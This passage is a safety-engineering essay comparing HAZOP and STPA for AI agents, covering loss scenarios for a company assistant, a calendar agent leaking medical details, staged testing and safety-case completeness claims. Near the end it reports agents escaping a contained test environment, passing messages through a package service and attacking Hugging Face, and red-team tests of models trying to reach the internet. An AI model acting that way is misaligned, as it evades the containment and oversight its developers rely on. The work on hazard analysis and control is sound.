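The examples resemble what a HAZOP team would get from NO, OTHER THAN, BEFORE and MORE, but differ mainly in naming a situation as well as an action. Naming the situation is useful because sending a price list is harmless in most situations, but it also creates work. If five yes-or-no conditions matter, such as whether a recipient is outside the company and whether a file is confidential, one action has 2⁵ = 32 possible situations. With four types for each situation, that makes 128 cases. STPA therefore still has the problem of too many combinations, and the team has to choose the situations that seem important.

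For the second example in the table, a loss scenario could run like this:

1. In March, the assistant stores the addresses of a five-person project team in memory. One member is a freelance consultant.
2. In June, the consultant's contract ends. The personnel department informs the employee by mail.
3. In July, the employee asks the assistant to send the new price list to the project team. The memory returns all five addresses.
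4. The mail reader returns the messages about the price list. The personnel department's message does not mention prices, so it is not among them.
5. The approval screen shows "Project team (5)" instead of names, and the employee approves the draft.
6. The mail sender delivers the list to all five people and confirms delivery. The consultant now works for a competitor.

The scenario involves six of the assistant's eight nodes, but it is hard to name one that deviated. The memory returned what it had stored, and the mail reader returned the messages relevant to the task. The flaw is missing feedback, because nothing updates the memory when a contract ends.

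A HAZOP team could find part of this by applying LATE to the memory, but only if it thought of the memory as something that needs updates. An STPA team finds the problem more directly by asking what information the model needs before it sends the list, and how it would get that information. The answer suggests a remedy. Before a confidential file goes out, the software could check each recipient against the current staff directory and show the employee the individual names. Information-flow labels would need the same directory, because a label that still listed the consultant as a permitted reader would let the mail through.

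STPA's concept of a process model fits a language model less well than a conventional program. In a conventional program, a team can inspect the variables to see what the process model contains. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is the text in the context window plus whatever the model learned in training. The team can read the text but can inspect little of what the model learned.

### The fertiliser plant

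The most favourable evidence for STPA comes from a study by Jamal and colleagues (2022). They compared a HAZOP and an STPA of a fertiliser plant's carbon-dioxide removal system, which had both automatic and human controls. Leveson describes the study in detail and calls it the most scientific comparison of the two methods.

A qualified team carried out the HAZOP before the plant began operating. Its leaders had decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The study produced 436 actions, most of them about alarms, interlocks, procedures and conditions such as "no flow".

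The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributing factor was a valve that supplied seal gas, which normally keeps process fluid from leaking past a machine's moving parts. The valve needed to close when the methanator (a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane) tripped, but the HAZOP had not identified this.

An STPA team then studied the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information available before the plant started. According to Leveson, only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrective actions that followed. The STPA team knew the plant less well than the HAZOP team. It was also less than half the size and had less than half the time, so it used less than a quarter of the working hours.

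The missed valve closure is the kind of hazard STPA should be good at finding. HAZOP looks for deviations from the design, and if the design contains no instruction to close the valve, leaving it open is not a deviation. An STPA team considers "close the seal-gas valve" as an action and asks when failing to take it would be dangerous. A HAZOP team might have found the same gap by going through the automatic trips a second time and asking what else has to happen when the methanator stops.

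Leveson also lists broader gaps in the HAZOP, including unsafe logic in automatic controllers, missing feedback, conflicting commands from two controllers and untested assumptions about what operators would do. Both methods found ordinary physical problems such as a blocked valve.

### How much one plant can prove

The researchers compared the methods on an incident that the HAZOP had already missed, which can make STPA look much better even if the two methods are equally good. Suppose each method finds 90% of serious hazards and their misses are independent. STPA will then find 90% of the hazards that HAZOP missed, while HAZOP, by definition, will find none of them. Testing both methods on hazards that STPA missed would reverse the scores.

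Keeping the teams unaware of the fire was sensible, but it does not solve this problem. A fairer test would be to choose plants before anyone knows which hazards each study missed, apply both methods, and wait to see which incidents occur, though that could take many years. A quicker one would be to insert known flaws into the designs of several systems and count how many each team finds.

One success is also weak evidence of how often STPA succeeds, because a method that finds only half of such hazards would still pass a single test half the time.

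The 436 actions can't be used to judge efficiency either, because Leveson does not report how many recommendations the STPA produced. The HAZOP team may have spent many hours on problems that never led to an incident because the plant fixed them. The STPA's smaller team and shorter time are still impressive, particularly given the team's limited knowledge of the plant, but they do not show that STPA would have replaced all the HAZOP's useful work.

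Leveson developed STPA, so she has an interest in the result. Her reference list also appears to include a Thomas among the study's authors. If this is John Thomas, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, the study was not independent of the method's promoters. Leveson acknowledges that scientific comparisons are only beginning and calls for more, including comparisons of cost. She argues that earlier studies often treated STPA unfairly because they compared HAZOP experts with teams new to STPA. This is a reasonable objection to results that favour HAZOP, but it does not make the fertiliser study more representative.

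Teaching examples are even weaker evidence. Thomas (2020) compares STPA with HAZOP and two other methods on a cooling system, but warns that he selected the STPA results to show key differences.

### Autonomous container carriers

A second comparison found much less difference. Heikkilä and colleagues studied a concept for a container terminal in which driverless carriers share roads with trucks, manually driven machines and people on foot. Central software plans the work and sends each carrier its route in stages. A separate system controls who may enter the area.

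Three researchers carried out the STPA, and two others carried out the HAZOP. All had several years of experience with traditional methods, but only one member of the STPA team had used STPA before. Before starting, the teams agreed on a common description of the system and exchanged some ideas in the process. The analyses took a similar amount of time.

The two methods led to mostly similar scenarios. Many of the new hazards involved commands that arrived late or in the wrong order, and both methods have prompts for these. The researchers intended to look for hazards that only one method was likely to reveal, but they report no list or count of them. Their account of what each method can do that the other can't comes mainly from comparing how the methods work.

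On that basis, they see three advantages for STPA. It covers hazards that arise even when the system works as designed, it calls for feedback on whether a command was carried out, and it requires the team to describe the context. An advantage of HAZOP is that a team can add its own guidewords for autonomous machines, although this team found none worth adding. HAZOP is also easier to learn, because participants understand "deviation" quickly, whereas STPA requires them to learn several new terms and some control engineering.

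| | Fertiliser plant | Container carriers |
|---|---|---|
| System | A real plant in operation | A concept |
| STPA team | Less than half the size of the HAZOP team | Three people, compared with two for HAZOP |
| Time for STPA | Less than half | Similar |
| Incident to check against | A hydrogen fire | None |
| Main result | Only STPA anticipated the incident | Mostly similar scenarios |
| Main weakness | The HAZOP had already missed the incident | No count of what each method missed |

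The results may differ because the HAZOP teams examined different things. In the container study, many of the findings were about commands between machines. A HAZOP team that applies the guideword LATE to the command "tell the carrier to stop" is doing almost the same thing as an STPA team. In the fertiliser plant, a standard HAZOP would have concentrated on flows and equipment. If this explanation is right, a HAZOP of an AI agent would benefit from applying guidewords to each tool call as well as to the tools and the data.

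The container study concludes that STPA complements HAZOP and might be able to replace it, but that more research is necessary. It does not show that the methods are equally good, because nobody knows which hazards both teams missed. Heikkilä and colleagues also note that the *STPA Handbook* claims STPA has always found everything traditional methods found and more, but cites no direct references to support this.

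### The case for a well-led HAZOP

HAZOP's defenders blame most missed hazards on poorly run studies. Process Improvement Institute, which has led thousands of HAZOPs, argues that the method finds nearly all major accident scenarios if the team has, among other things, an experienced leader, experts from the unit, accurate drawings and procedures, and a good understanding of the chemistry. The team must also separately study startup, shutdown, and maintenance on running equipment, usually by applying guidewords to each step of the procedure.

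The last condition matters most. The firm says that 70% to 80% of major accidents occur outside routine operation, but that more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited do not properly cover non-routine operation. It recommends closing this gap before addressing any other limitation.

Several accidents in earlier sections fit this description. The Moerdijk reactor exploded during a restart, the Torrance refinery was in standby, the Bayer plant was starting up, and workers at La Porte were trying to restart a stopped unit. These accidents are well known, not randomly sampled, so they do not confirm the firm's percentages, but they make its advice more convincing.

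The same advice applies to an agent. Suppose the company assistant crashes after ordering 500 parts but before recording the order. When it restarts, it finds no record of the order and orders another 500. A HAZOP of normal operation could easily miss this, while a team studying the restart procedure would ask what happens if a step runs twice. The team should also study the first day after the provider updates the model, and what the assistant does when a tool is unavailable.

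The firm also tested how much the choice of team matters by having two equally expert teams study the same unit at several sites. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. If the misses were independent, both teams would miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the major scenarios.

But the teams used the same method, so hazards that neither could find with it would not appear in the comparison. Suppose a unit has 200 major scenarios, including 20 that no team can find node by node. If each team finds 95% of the other 180, it finds 171 and misses 29, or 14.5% of the total. Comparing the teams would still give a miss rate of 5%, because neither has found any of the 20.

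The firm also claims that when a study meets the conditions, any accident that later occurs already appears in the HAZOP report. This is encouraging, but the firm publishes no data to check it against and has a commercial interest in HAZOP. The claim also depends on what counts as appearing in the report. ExxonMobil's reviews had listed the leaking heat exchanger at Torrance, but they recorded only a financial consequence, not that the leak could contribute to an explosion.

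### Omissions in accident investigations

Accident investigations provide some outside evidence. In *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, Kaszniak (2009) used cases from the CSB, where he worked, to examine why hazard studies of all kinds, not just HAZOPs, had failed. He concluded that people continued to misapply the techniques, which left hazards "either undetected or unappreciated".

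This partly supports the defenders, because better practice could correct misapplication. However, American companies had used such studies voluntarily for more than 30 years, and regulations had required them for certain highly hazardous processes since the early 1990s. If misuse was still causing problems after that time, a company cannot assume its own study meets Process Improvement Institute's conditions.

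Kaszniak's distinction between undetected and unappreciated hazards also affects the choice of remedy. STPA may help a team detect an interaction it would otherwise miss. It helps less if the team records the interaction but underestimates it, as DuPont did with the blocked pipe at La Porte. According to Heikkilä and colleagues, neither STPA nor HAZOP has its own way of ranking hazards.

A review of CSB cases cannot show how often hazard studies fail, because the CSB investigates accidents and the review therefore leaves out plants where a good study prevented an accident. The review also cannot separate the effect of a weak method from that of a weak team unless someone repeats the study with a better team.

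A more recent list of common mistakes, published by AIChE, includes both kinds of problem. Some, such as poor documentation and too little team involvement, would damage any method. But the list begins with stopping the analysis at "overpressurization" and overlooking where a relief system discharges. A team that makes either mistake may never ask where the escaping material goes, and the answer often lies outside the node.

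### STPA for a calendar agent

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI agents but have not yet compared it with HAZOP for this use. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email.

In their example, a user schedules treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and notifies the colleague by email, but the email mentions the treatment. There is no attacker, and each tool does what it should.

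Doshi and colleagues start with everyone the agent affects and what they value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other participants value timely news, so another loss is a late notification. From these losses, the researchers derive two requirements and turn them into rules that software can check:

- A mail must not contain data that its recipient is not allowed to see, and nobody may see the details of an event they are not attending.
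- After every change to an event, the agent must immediately send one mail to each attendee.

 The colleague is not attending the treatment, so its details must stay out of his mail unless the user agrees to include them.

Separate software would enforce the rules by intercepting each tool call before it runs, so the agent could not ignore them. It has four possible responses:

| Response | Example in the calendar agent |
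|---|---|
| Block | Private data is about to go into a mail |
| Require | An attendee must receive a mail after a change |
| Allow without asking | The first notification to each attendee after a change |
| Ask the user | A mail might need to include private information |

To apply the rules, the software needs information on which data is private and which tools can send data out. Doshi and colleagues propose adding compulsory labels with this information to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to language models.

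They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Its analyser checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed limit. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants.

This is a stronger check than trying a few examples, but it applies only to the model in Alloy, and it would miss a leak that needs more steps than the limit. The check also depends on correct labels. If a calendar tool labels the title of the medical appointment "public", the software would not block it.

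The rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that blocks all mail after the agent has listed the user's events. But if the agent lists events to find a conflict and then moves a meeting, the second rule requires it to notify the attendees by mail, which the policy forbids. The discharge at Moerdijk similarly had to be both open and closed. The researchers suggest a more flexible alternative, which hides unrelated events from the model before it writes the mail. An analyser like Alloy is useful here because it can show that no permitted sequence completes the task.

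Doshi and colleagues still plan to build the enforcement software for real agents, find an efficient way to write and maintain labels, and test the process on a wider range of tools. They also plan to measure how many risky interactions the process covers, how much usefulness the agent loses, and whether users tire of the questions. The study has not yet shown that STPA finds hazards in agents that another method would miss. Its procedure goes from losses to harmful behaviour without drawing a control structure or working through the four types of unsafe action, so the study is only a partial test of STPA.

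The researchers chose an agent with a narrow task because precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose one. STPA therefore shares a difficulty with HAZOP, whose design intents are also hard to write for general-purpose agents. The rule "Only attendees may see event details" works for a calendar agent, but an assistant that handles all of an employee's correspondence would need many more rules and exceptions.

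*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. The tool's controllers include the model, the software that validates its answers, a voting mechanism and the engineer on call. The analysis led to 21 principles for the tool's output and 8 for the machinery around it, each tied to a specific point in the code. As support, the paper describes running the tool on its own design with several advanced models. This is a useful consistency check, but models tend to share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a separate analysis by people would be.

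### When the control structure is wrong

STPA depends on its control structure just as HAZOP depends on its drawings. If an arrow is missing from the diagram, the team will not ask what could go wrong along it. Heikkilä and colleagues found it very difficult to draw the structure without a detailed description of the system. They also found it hard to judge whether a finished diagram was complete, because STPA leaves out detail by design to keep complex systems manageable.

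Leaving out detail can hide the interactions the team is looking for. Suppose the company assistant can run twelve research sub-agents at once. A team would probably draw them as one box, since they all receive similar instructions and return similar answers. The diagram would then not show one sub-agent reading another's notes. A diagram of OpenAI's test environment could have had the same gap, with one box for the agents, another for the package service and nothing to show that the service would carry messages.

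Some interactions also involve no control. The two shops' pricing agents described earlier never give each other instructions, but each responds to the other's price. An STPA team could include the market as a process that both agents influence, but it would first have to recognise that the other shop's agent matters.

STPA does have one advantage over HAZOP here, because the team has to draw the diagram for the analysis and may notice while doing so that a controller has no feedback or that two controllers command the same valve. Heikkilä and colleagues found drawing the diagram useful even before the analysis began. A HAZOP team that receives finished drawings has less reason to question what is missing from them.

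Even so, a team needs a way to find out that its picture of the system was wrong. In *HAZOP*, Pasman and Rogers recommend learning from near misses and disturbances after a study is complete, both to find scenarios it overlooked and to identify new ones as the plant changes. For AI agents, much of this learning can happen before they do any real work.

### Testing agents in stages

The gradual testing that Reid and colleagues recommend has four stages, each of which checks what the earlier ones suggested.

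| Stage | What it involves | Example for the company assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simplified scenarios that test coordination and decisions | A made-up mailbox and fictional customers |
| Sandbox | Realistic conditions in isolation | Copies of company files and a mail sender that delivers nothing |
| Pilot | Limited real use with extra controls and human oversight | Ten employees, who approve every mail |
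| Full deployment | Monitoring for known failures and ways to discover unknown ones | All employees, with logs and an easy way to report problems |

If two stages give different results, the organisation investigates before moving on. For example, if the assistant always chooses the right recipient in simulation but often chooses the wrong one in the sandbox, the simulated address book may have contained too few people with similar names.

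Reid and colleagues consider simulation the main tool before deployment because agents respond to their accumulated history. An agent may behave well on its first message but differently after 50 exchanges with other agents, so testing single prompts is not enough. In a simulation, the team can make a tool fail, add agents to see whether behaviour changes suddenly at a certain number, or insert a faulty agent to see how far its mistakes spread.

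The team can also test scenarios from an STPA. In the price list example, it could end a fictional consultant's contract and check whether the assistant still writes to him. But this tests only a scenario the team has already thought of. Longer runs with varied tasks are more likely to reveal an interaction nobody expected.

Simulations often run for a short time and give agents fewer tools and tidier information than they will have in practice. To allow for these differences, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor. If an agent fails in 2% of simulated tasks and the factor is 5, the team plans for a 10% failure rate. The factor should be smaller when there is good evidence that the simulation resembles real use, but choosing it still requires judgement.

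When no failures occur, the team should apply the factor to the upper confidence limit on the failure rate, because multiplying an observed rate of zero still gives zero. If 299 independent runs produce no failure, the true rate in the simulation could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. With a factor of 5, the team should allow for a rate of up to about 5% in real use. Reid and colleagues warn against treating a lack of observed failures as proof of safety, and recommend creating difficult conditions instead of only repeating normal ones.

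A pilot can also make the agents look safer than they are. Reid and colleagues point out that closer human oversight may hide coordination problems that appear when people are less involved. Suppose the ten employees approve 2,000 mails and correct the recipient in 30 of them. No mail reaches the wrong person, but 1.5% would have without the corrections, so the company should count corrections as well as harm before it removes the approval step.

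A pass at any stage covers only the agents as tested. Reid and colleagues say that a new tool or a reworded prompt effectively creates a different agent, so the company may need to repeat earlier stages. They suggest trying several wordings with the same meaning to see whether the group's behaviour changes. If it does, a small update after deployment could invalidate much of the evidence from testing.

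The proposal assumes that one organisation controls the configuration of every agent. The company can rehearse conversations between its own assistants, but it needs a supplier's cooperation to put the supplier's agent in its sandbox. It can simulate that agent, although the supplier may change the real one without notice.

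## Completeness claims in a safety case

Before the company deploys its assistant, it has to decide what claims its hazard studies and tests support. Engineers can set out these claims in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

In a safety case, the company often lists the hazards and shows that it has controlled each one. If the list omits a hazard, the system can be unsafe even if everything the company says about the others is true. The safety case therefore also needs a completeness claim, which states that the list contains all relevant hazards.

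### The argument from process

Readers can't tell from a list of hazards which ones are missing, so a company may argue that the list is complete by describing how it was made. The company's argument is that readers can trust the list because a competent team followed a recognised method and covered the whole system.

The HAZOP standard seems to support this argument. BSI makes a trained and experienced study leader responsible for comprehensive coverage and expects specialists from several disciplines to take part. But it also describes the examination as a "creative process" that relies on their intuition and good judgement, so following the procedure does not guarantee comprehensive coverage.

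Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The team examined every node for every guideword.
2. In each node, the team found every hazard that people can recognise from that node alone.
3. People can recognise every hazard from at least one node alone.
4. Therefore, the team found every hazard.

The worksheets support the first premise, and the team's qualifications support the second, though imperfectly, because even expert teams miss some scenarios. The conclusion also requires the third premise, which is easy to leave out because it does not appear in the worksheets.

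Let *H* be the set of the system's hazards, and let *Rᵢ* be the set of hazards that people can recognise from node *i* alone. A perfect team that reviews *n* nodes one at a time finds *R₁* ∪ *R₂* ∪ … ∪ *Rₙ*. The completeness claim is true only if this union contains all of *H*. Any hazard outside the union is a cross-node interaction hazard.

One counterexample is enough to refute the third premise. In the reactor example, a 15% drop in A's flow and a 15% rise in B's are each safe alone, but together they could cause an explosion. If each line's design intent covers only its own flow, the combined hazard won't appear on either line's worksheet.

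The third premise would be true if the team wrote every dangerous relation between nodes into a design intent, as the HAZOP standard does for the A line. But the team would have to know all those relations before the study began, and finding them is one reason to do the study.

A more experienced team makes the second premise more credible but not the third, so the company needs either a different kind of study or a narrower conclusion.

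### Where the hazard list enters the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing an argument as a diagram that shows what each claim depends on. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body, publishes the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A "goal" is a claim, a "strategy" explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and a "solution" refers to evidence. Authors can also attach context and assumptions.

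One of the standard's diagrams has the claim "System is acceptably safe to operate" at the top. The strategy is to argue over all hazards, and the claims below it are that hazard 1 and hazard 2 have been dealt with. A separate diagram attaches a hazard list to the same strategy as context. A small black square on the line to the list marks that there is another argument for why the list deserves confidence.

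Another diagram, about software within a larger system, includes the assumption that "All system hazards have been correctly identified". This may be reasonable for a software team that receives the hazard list from somebody else, but whoever supplies the list still has to justify the assumption.

SCSC uses an insulin pump to show how a safety case can address remaining doubts. Analysts identify a doubt, look for evidence that it is justified, and ask how much it would weaken the conclusion if it were. For example, a patient might alter the pump, so that the design documents no longer describe it. In SCSC's example, nobody has reported such tampering, and the pump's own checks would probably reveal it.

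The same approach gives a worse result for a hazard list that comes only from a node-by-node HAZOP, because the team never examined combinations. Accidents such as the Torrance explosion show that combinations matter, and nothing else in a hazard-by-hazard argument would reveal a missing combination.

GSN also lets a reviewer attach a challenge to any part of the diagram. SCSC warns that reviewers easily challenge a piece of evidence when the fault is in how the author uses it. For example, a HAZOP's worksheets may be entirely accurate, but the author may be wrong to infer from them that the list of hazards is complete. Repeating the worksheets would not answer a challenge to that inference.

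### Contracts between modules

Large safety cases can consist of modules, often because different teams or companies build different parts of the system. Each module contains its own argument and lists the claims that other modules may use. A "contract" records which claim in one module supports which claim in another.

SCSC lists four checks for every contract. They work like this for the company assistant, with one module for the mail sender and one for memory:

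| Check | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal matching | Does one module provide the claim that the other needs? | The mail module needs "every stored address belongs to a current recipient", but the memory module offers "memory returns addresses exactly as stored" |
| Consistency | Do both claims apply under the same conditions? | The mail module covers the whole week, but somebody updates the addresses only from Monday to Friday |
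| Cross-references | Does the other module really contain the claim? | The mail module cites a claim that the memory team has since deleted |
| Sufficiency | Are the supporting claims enough together? | Current addresses do not show that each recipient may read the attachment |

The first check would have exposed the flaw in the previous section's price list example, in which the assistant wrote to a consultant whose contract had ended. Both modules could be correct, but the claim made about the memory module is weaker than the one the mail module relies on.

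A contract starts from a claim that someone has asked another module to support, so it does not help with an interaction that neither module's author has thought of. In OpenAI's test environment, a module for the agents could have relied on the package service to supply software, and the service's module could have shown that it did. Neither author would have had reason to write "the service does not carry messages between agents".

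The safety case therefore needs a separate claim that interactions between modules do not cause harm. This claim has two parts because each needs different evidence. The first is that the intended interactions are safe, and a team can examine these one by one. The second is that there are no harmful unintended interactions, which requires evidence such as isolation, attack tests and logs.

One of SCSC's example diagrams has a place for such a claim. It has separate modules for integration, alongside those for the applications and the operating system. The diagram does not develop their arguments, so an author who copies the structure still has to write them.

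Even if each agent were proved safe in its own module, the safety case would still need a separate claim about their interactions. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

### A claim for the company assistant

The company could write this completeness claim for its assistant:

> In release 4, the hazard list contains every serious hazard that can arise from the eight nodes and the listed connections between them. It covers any one listed deviation, any two listed deviations in different nodes, and any combination of the three permissions (reading private data, reading outside text and sending data outside) when no node deviates. The claim applies in normal use and after a restart, for one employee who has at most 12 sub-agents and three months of stored memory and who approves every email to an outsider. It is void if the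 model, a tool, a permission or the standing instructions change, or if a log shows an unlisted connection.

The claim "the list contains every serious hazard" is stronger than "the team looked for every serious hazard", which would be true even if the team had found nothing. The stronger claim can turn out to be false, so the company needs evidence for each part of it.

| Clause | Supporting evidence |
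|---|---|
| Nodes | Worksheets for all eight nodes, the team's qualifications, and a list of the installed tools and their versions |
| Connections | A review of each connection and shared place, and logs that show who wrote and read each item |
| Combinations | A worksheet for pairs of deviations, an STPA of the main actions, and tests with all eight permission settings |
| Operating conditions | Tests of restarts and of three months of simulated work with planted errors, and software that enforces the limits |
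| Changes that void the claim | A version check that suspends the assistant until somebody has reviewed the change |

The claim stops at combinations of two deviations because reviewing larger combinations takes much longer. If the team lists five deviations for each of the eight nodes, there are 40 single deviations. The 28 pairs of nodes give 28 × 25 = 700 combinations of two deviations, and the 56 groups of three nodes give 56 × 125 = 7,000 combinations of three. At five minutes each, the single deviations take a little over three hours to review, the combinations of two take 58 hours, and the combinations of three take 583 hours.

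Automated tests could include all 7,000 triples in fewer than 350 runs by making every node deviate in most runs. But one deviation can then hide another. For example, if the employee does not answer a request for approval, no mail goes out, so a wrong recipient does no harm. The company should run such tests but would need better evidence before it extended the claim to triples.

The earlier examples show what this wording covers. Sending the salary list to the wrong Anna Novak requires two deviations, so the claim covers it. The claim covers sending the price list to the consultant only if the team listed "memory returns an outdated address" as a deviation. An accident that requires four conditions, like the one at Torrance, could fall outside the claim.

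Reid and colleagues recommend "convergent evidence" from several kinds of assessment, such as simulations, records of real use and attempts to make the agents fail. This evidence is most convincing when the methods have different weaknesses. A worksheet and a simulation based on the same incomplete list of connections would miss the same hazard.

### Complete relative to a model

A critic could object that the new completeness claim repeats the mistake made with the HAZOP, which was complete only for individual nodes. The interaction analysis is complete only for the nodes, connections and deviations that somebody listed.

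This is correct, and analysing the same list further cannot remove the problem. SCSC acknowledges that it is extremely difficult to know which background information matters in a complex system. Its example of a subtle error is a test computer whose processor runs at a different speed from the one in the finished product.

The company can still estimate how incomplete its list is by comparing two sources. Suppose the design description contains 30 connections, the logs contain 28, and 24 appear in both. The description then includes 24/28, or about 86%, of the connections in the logs. If the logs are a fair sample, the description includes about the same share of all connections, so the estimated total is 30 ÷ (24/28) = 35. The two sources together contain 30 + 28 − 24 = 34, so about one connection is missing from both.

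The estimate is probably too low, because a rarely used connection is likely to be missing from both sources. For example, no log would have shown the valves at La Porte as open before the night somebody opened them.

The drafted claim is still better than "all hazards were identified" because readers can check the model it relies on. An engineer who finds a ninth node or an unlisted connection knows that the claim no longer holds. With the unqualified claim, the same engineer might not realise that the discovery mattered.

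### Whether the claim can support deployment

A manager who reads all the qualifications may ask why the company should deploy the assistant at all. The claim does not cover three simultaneous deviations, a second employee or a model update, any of which could easily occur.

Leaving out the qualifications would make the claim larger without adding evidence for it. The company needs other claims that limit the harm from hazards it has not listed. For example, it could move salaries and confidential prices to a server that the assistant cannot reach. If that separation holds, no interaction inside the assistant can disclose them, however many deviations it involves. The company could also start with only ten employees using the assistant and a limit on outside mail.

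This answer works when the company can tolerate the worst remaining outcome. It is much weaker for a reactor that could explode or a model that could break into other companies' systems, because the first unlisted hazard to occur may do unacceptable harm. The limits can also fail through the same kind of oversight, as when OpenAI's agents got out of an environment meant to contain them. If the worst outcome is intolerable and the developer cannot establish a reliable limit, the qualified claim is too weak to justify going ahead.

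The list of changes also creates a lot of review work. If the provider updates the model six times a year and the team reviews all 700 pairs after each update, the meetings take 350 hours a year. Reviewing only the 175 pairs that include the language model would take about 15 hours per update. But the file search and the mail sender affect each other through the model, so a new model can change how that pair interacts too. A contract that lets the company keep one model version for a year would be a better way to save time, provided the old version has no serious flaw.

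### Current practice for frontier AI

Safety cases are fairly new to AI developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal did not cover companies that build products on those models, so it would not have applied to the company behind the assistant.

OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level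 of capability.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training safety guidelines include attack tests on every service that a model could touch during training, such as a cache of web pages. 卜淑情 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that a second team member must write a dissent for each safety case, looking for holes in it and assessing the risk independently. The training team has to respond, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run.

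| Part of the drafted claim | Nearest guideline at OpenAI | What the drafted claim adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes and connections | Attack tests on every service the model could touch | A list of permitted connections, to compare with the logs |
| Combinations | A written dissent on each safety case | A statement of how many deviations the team combined |
| Operating conditions | The guidelines cover reinforcement learning only | Limits on the number of agents and on memory |
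| Changes that void the claim | A plan to pause affected runs if a new problem may invalidate the case | A list of changes that require a review before anyone finds a problem |

The guidelines in these accounts do not call for a developer to state which interactions it examined. The dissent comes closest, because its author can raise any gap in the argument, including the assumption that hazards stay within one component, but doing so is up to the author. If the guidelines required a statement about interactions, every safety case would have to say which ones were examined.

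By November 2026, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI judges at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. This tests directly for connections that nobody has listed, such as the message board of July. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a later model may find a route that these models missed.

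An interaction can also go unnoticed when separate documents cover its parts. The September guidelines don't cover deployment, while the risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test had learned in training that unofficial message channels could be useful. A training safety case that considered only harm at that stage could have accepted this habit as a nuisance. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, where reviewers could ask what the model has learned that would be more dangerous with wider access.
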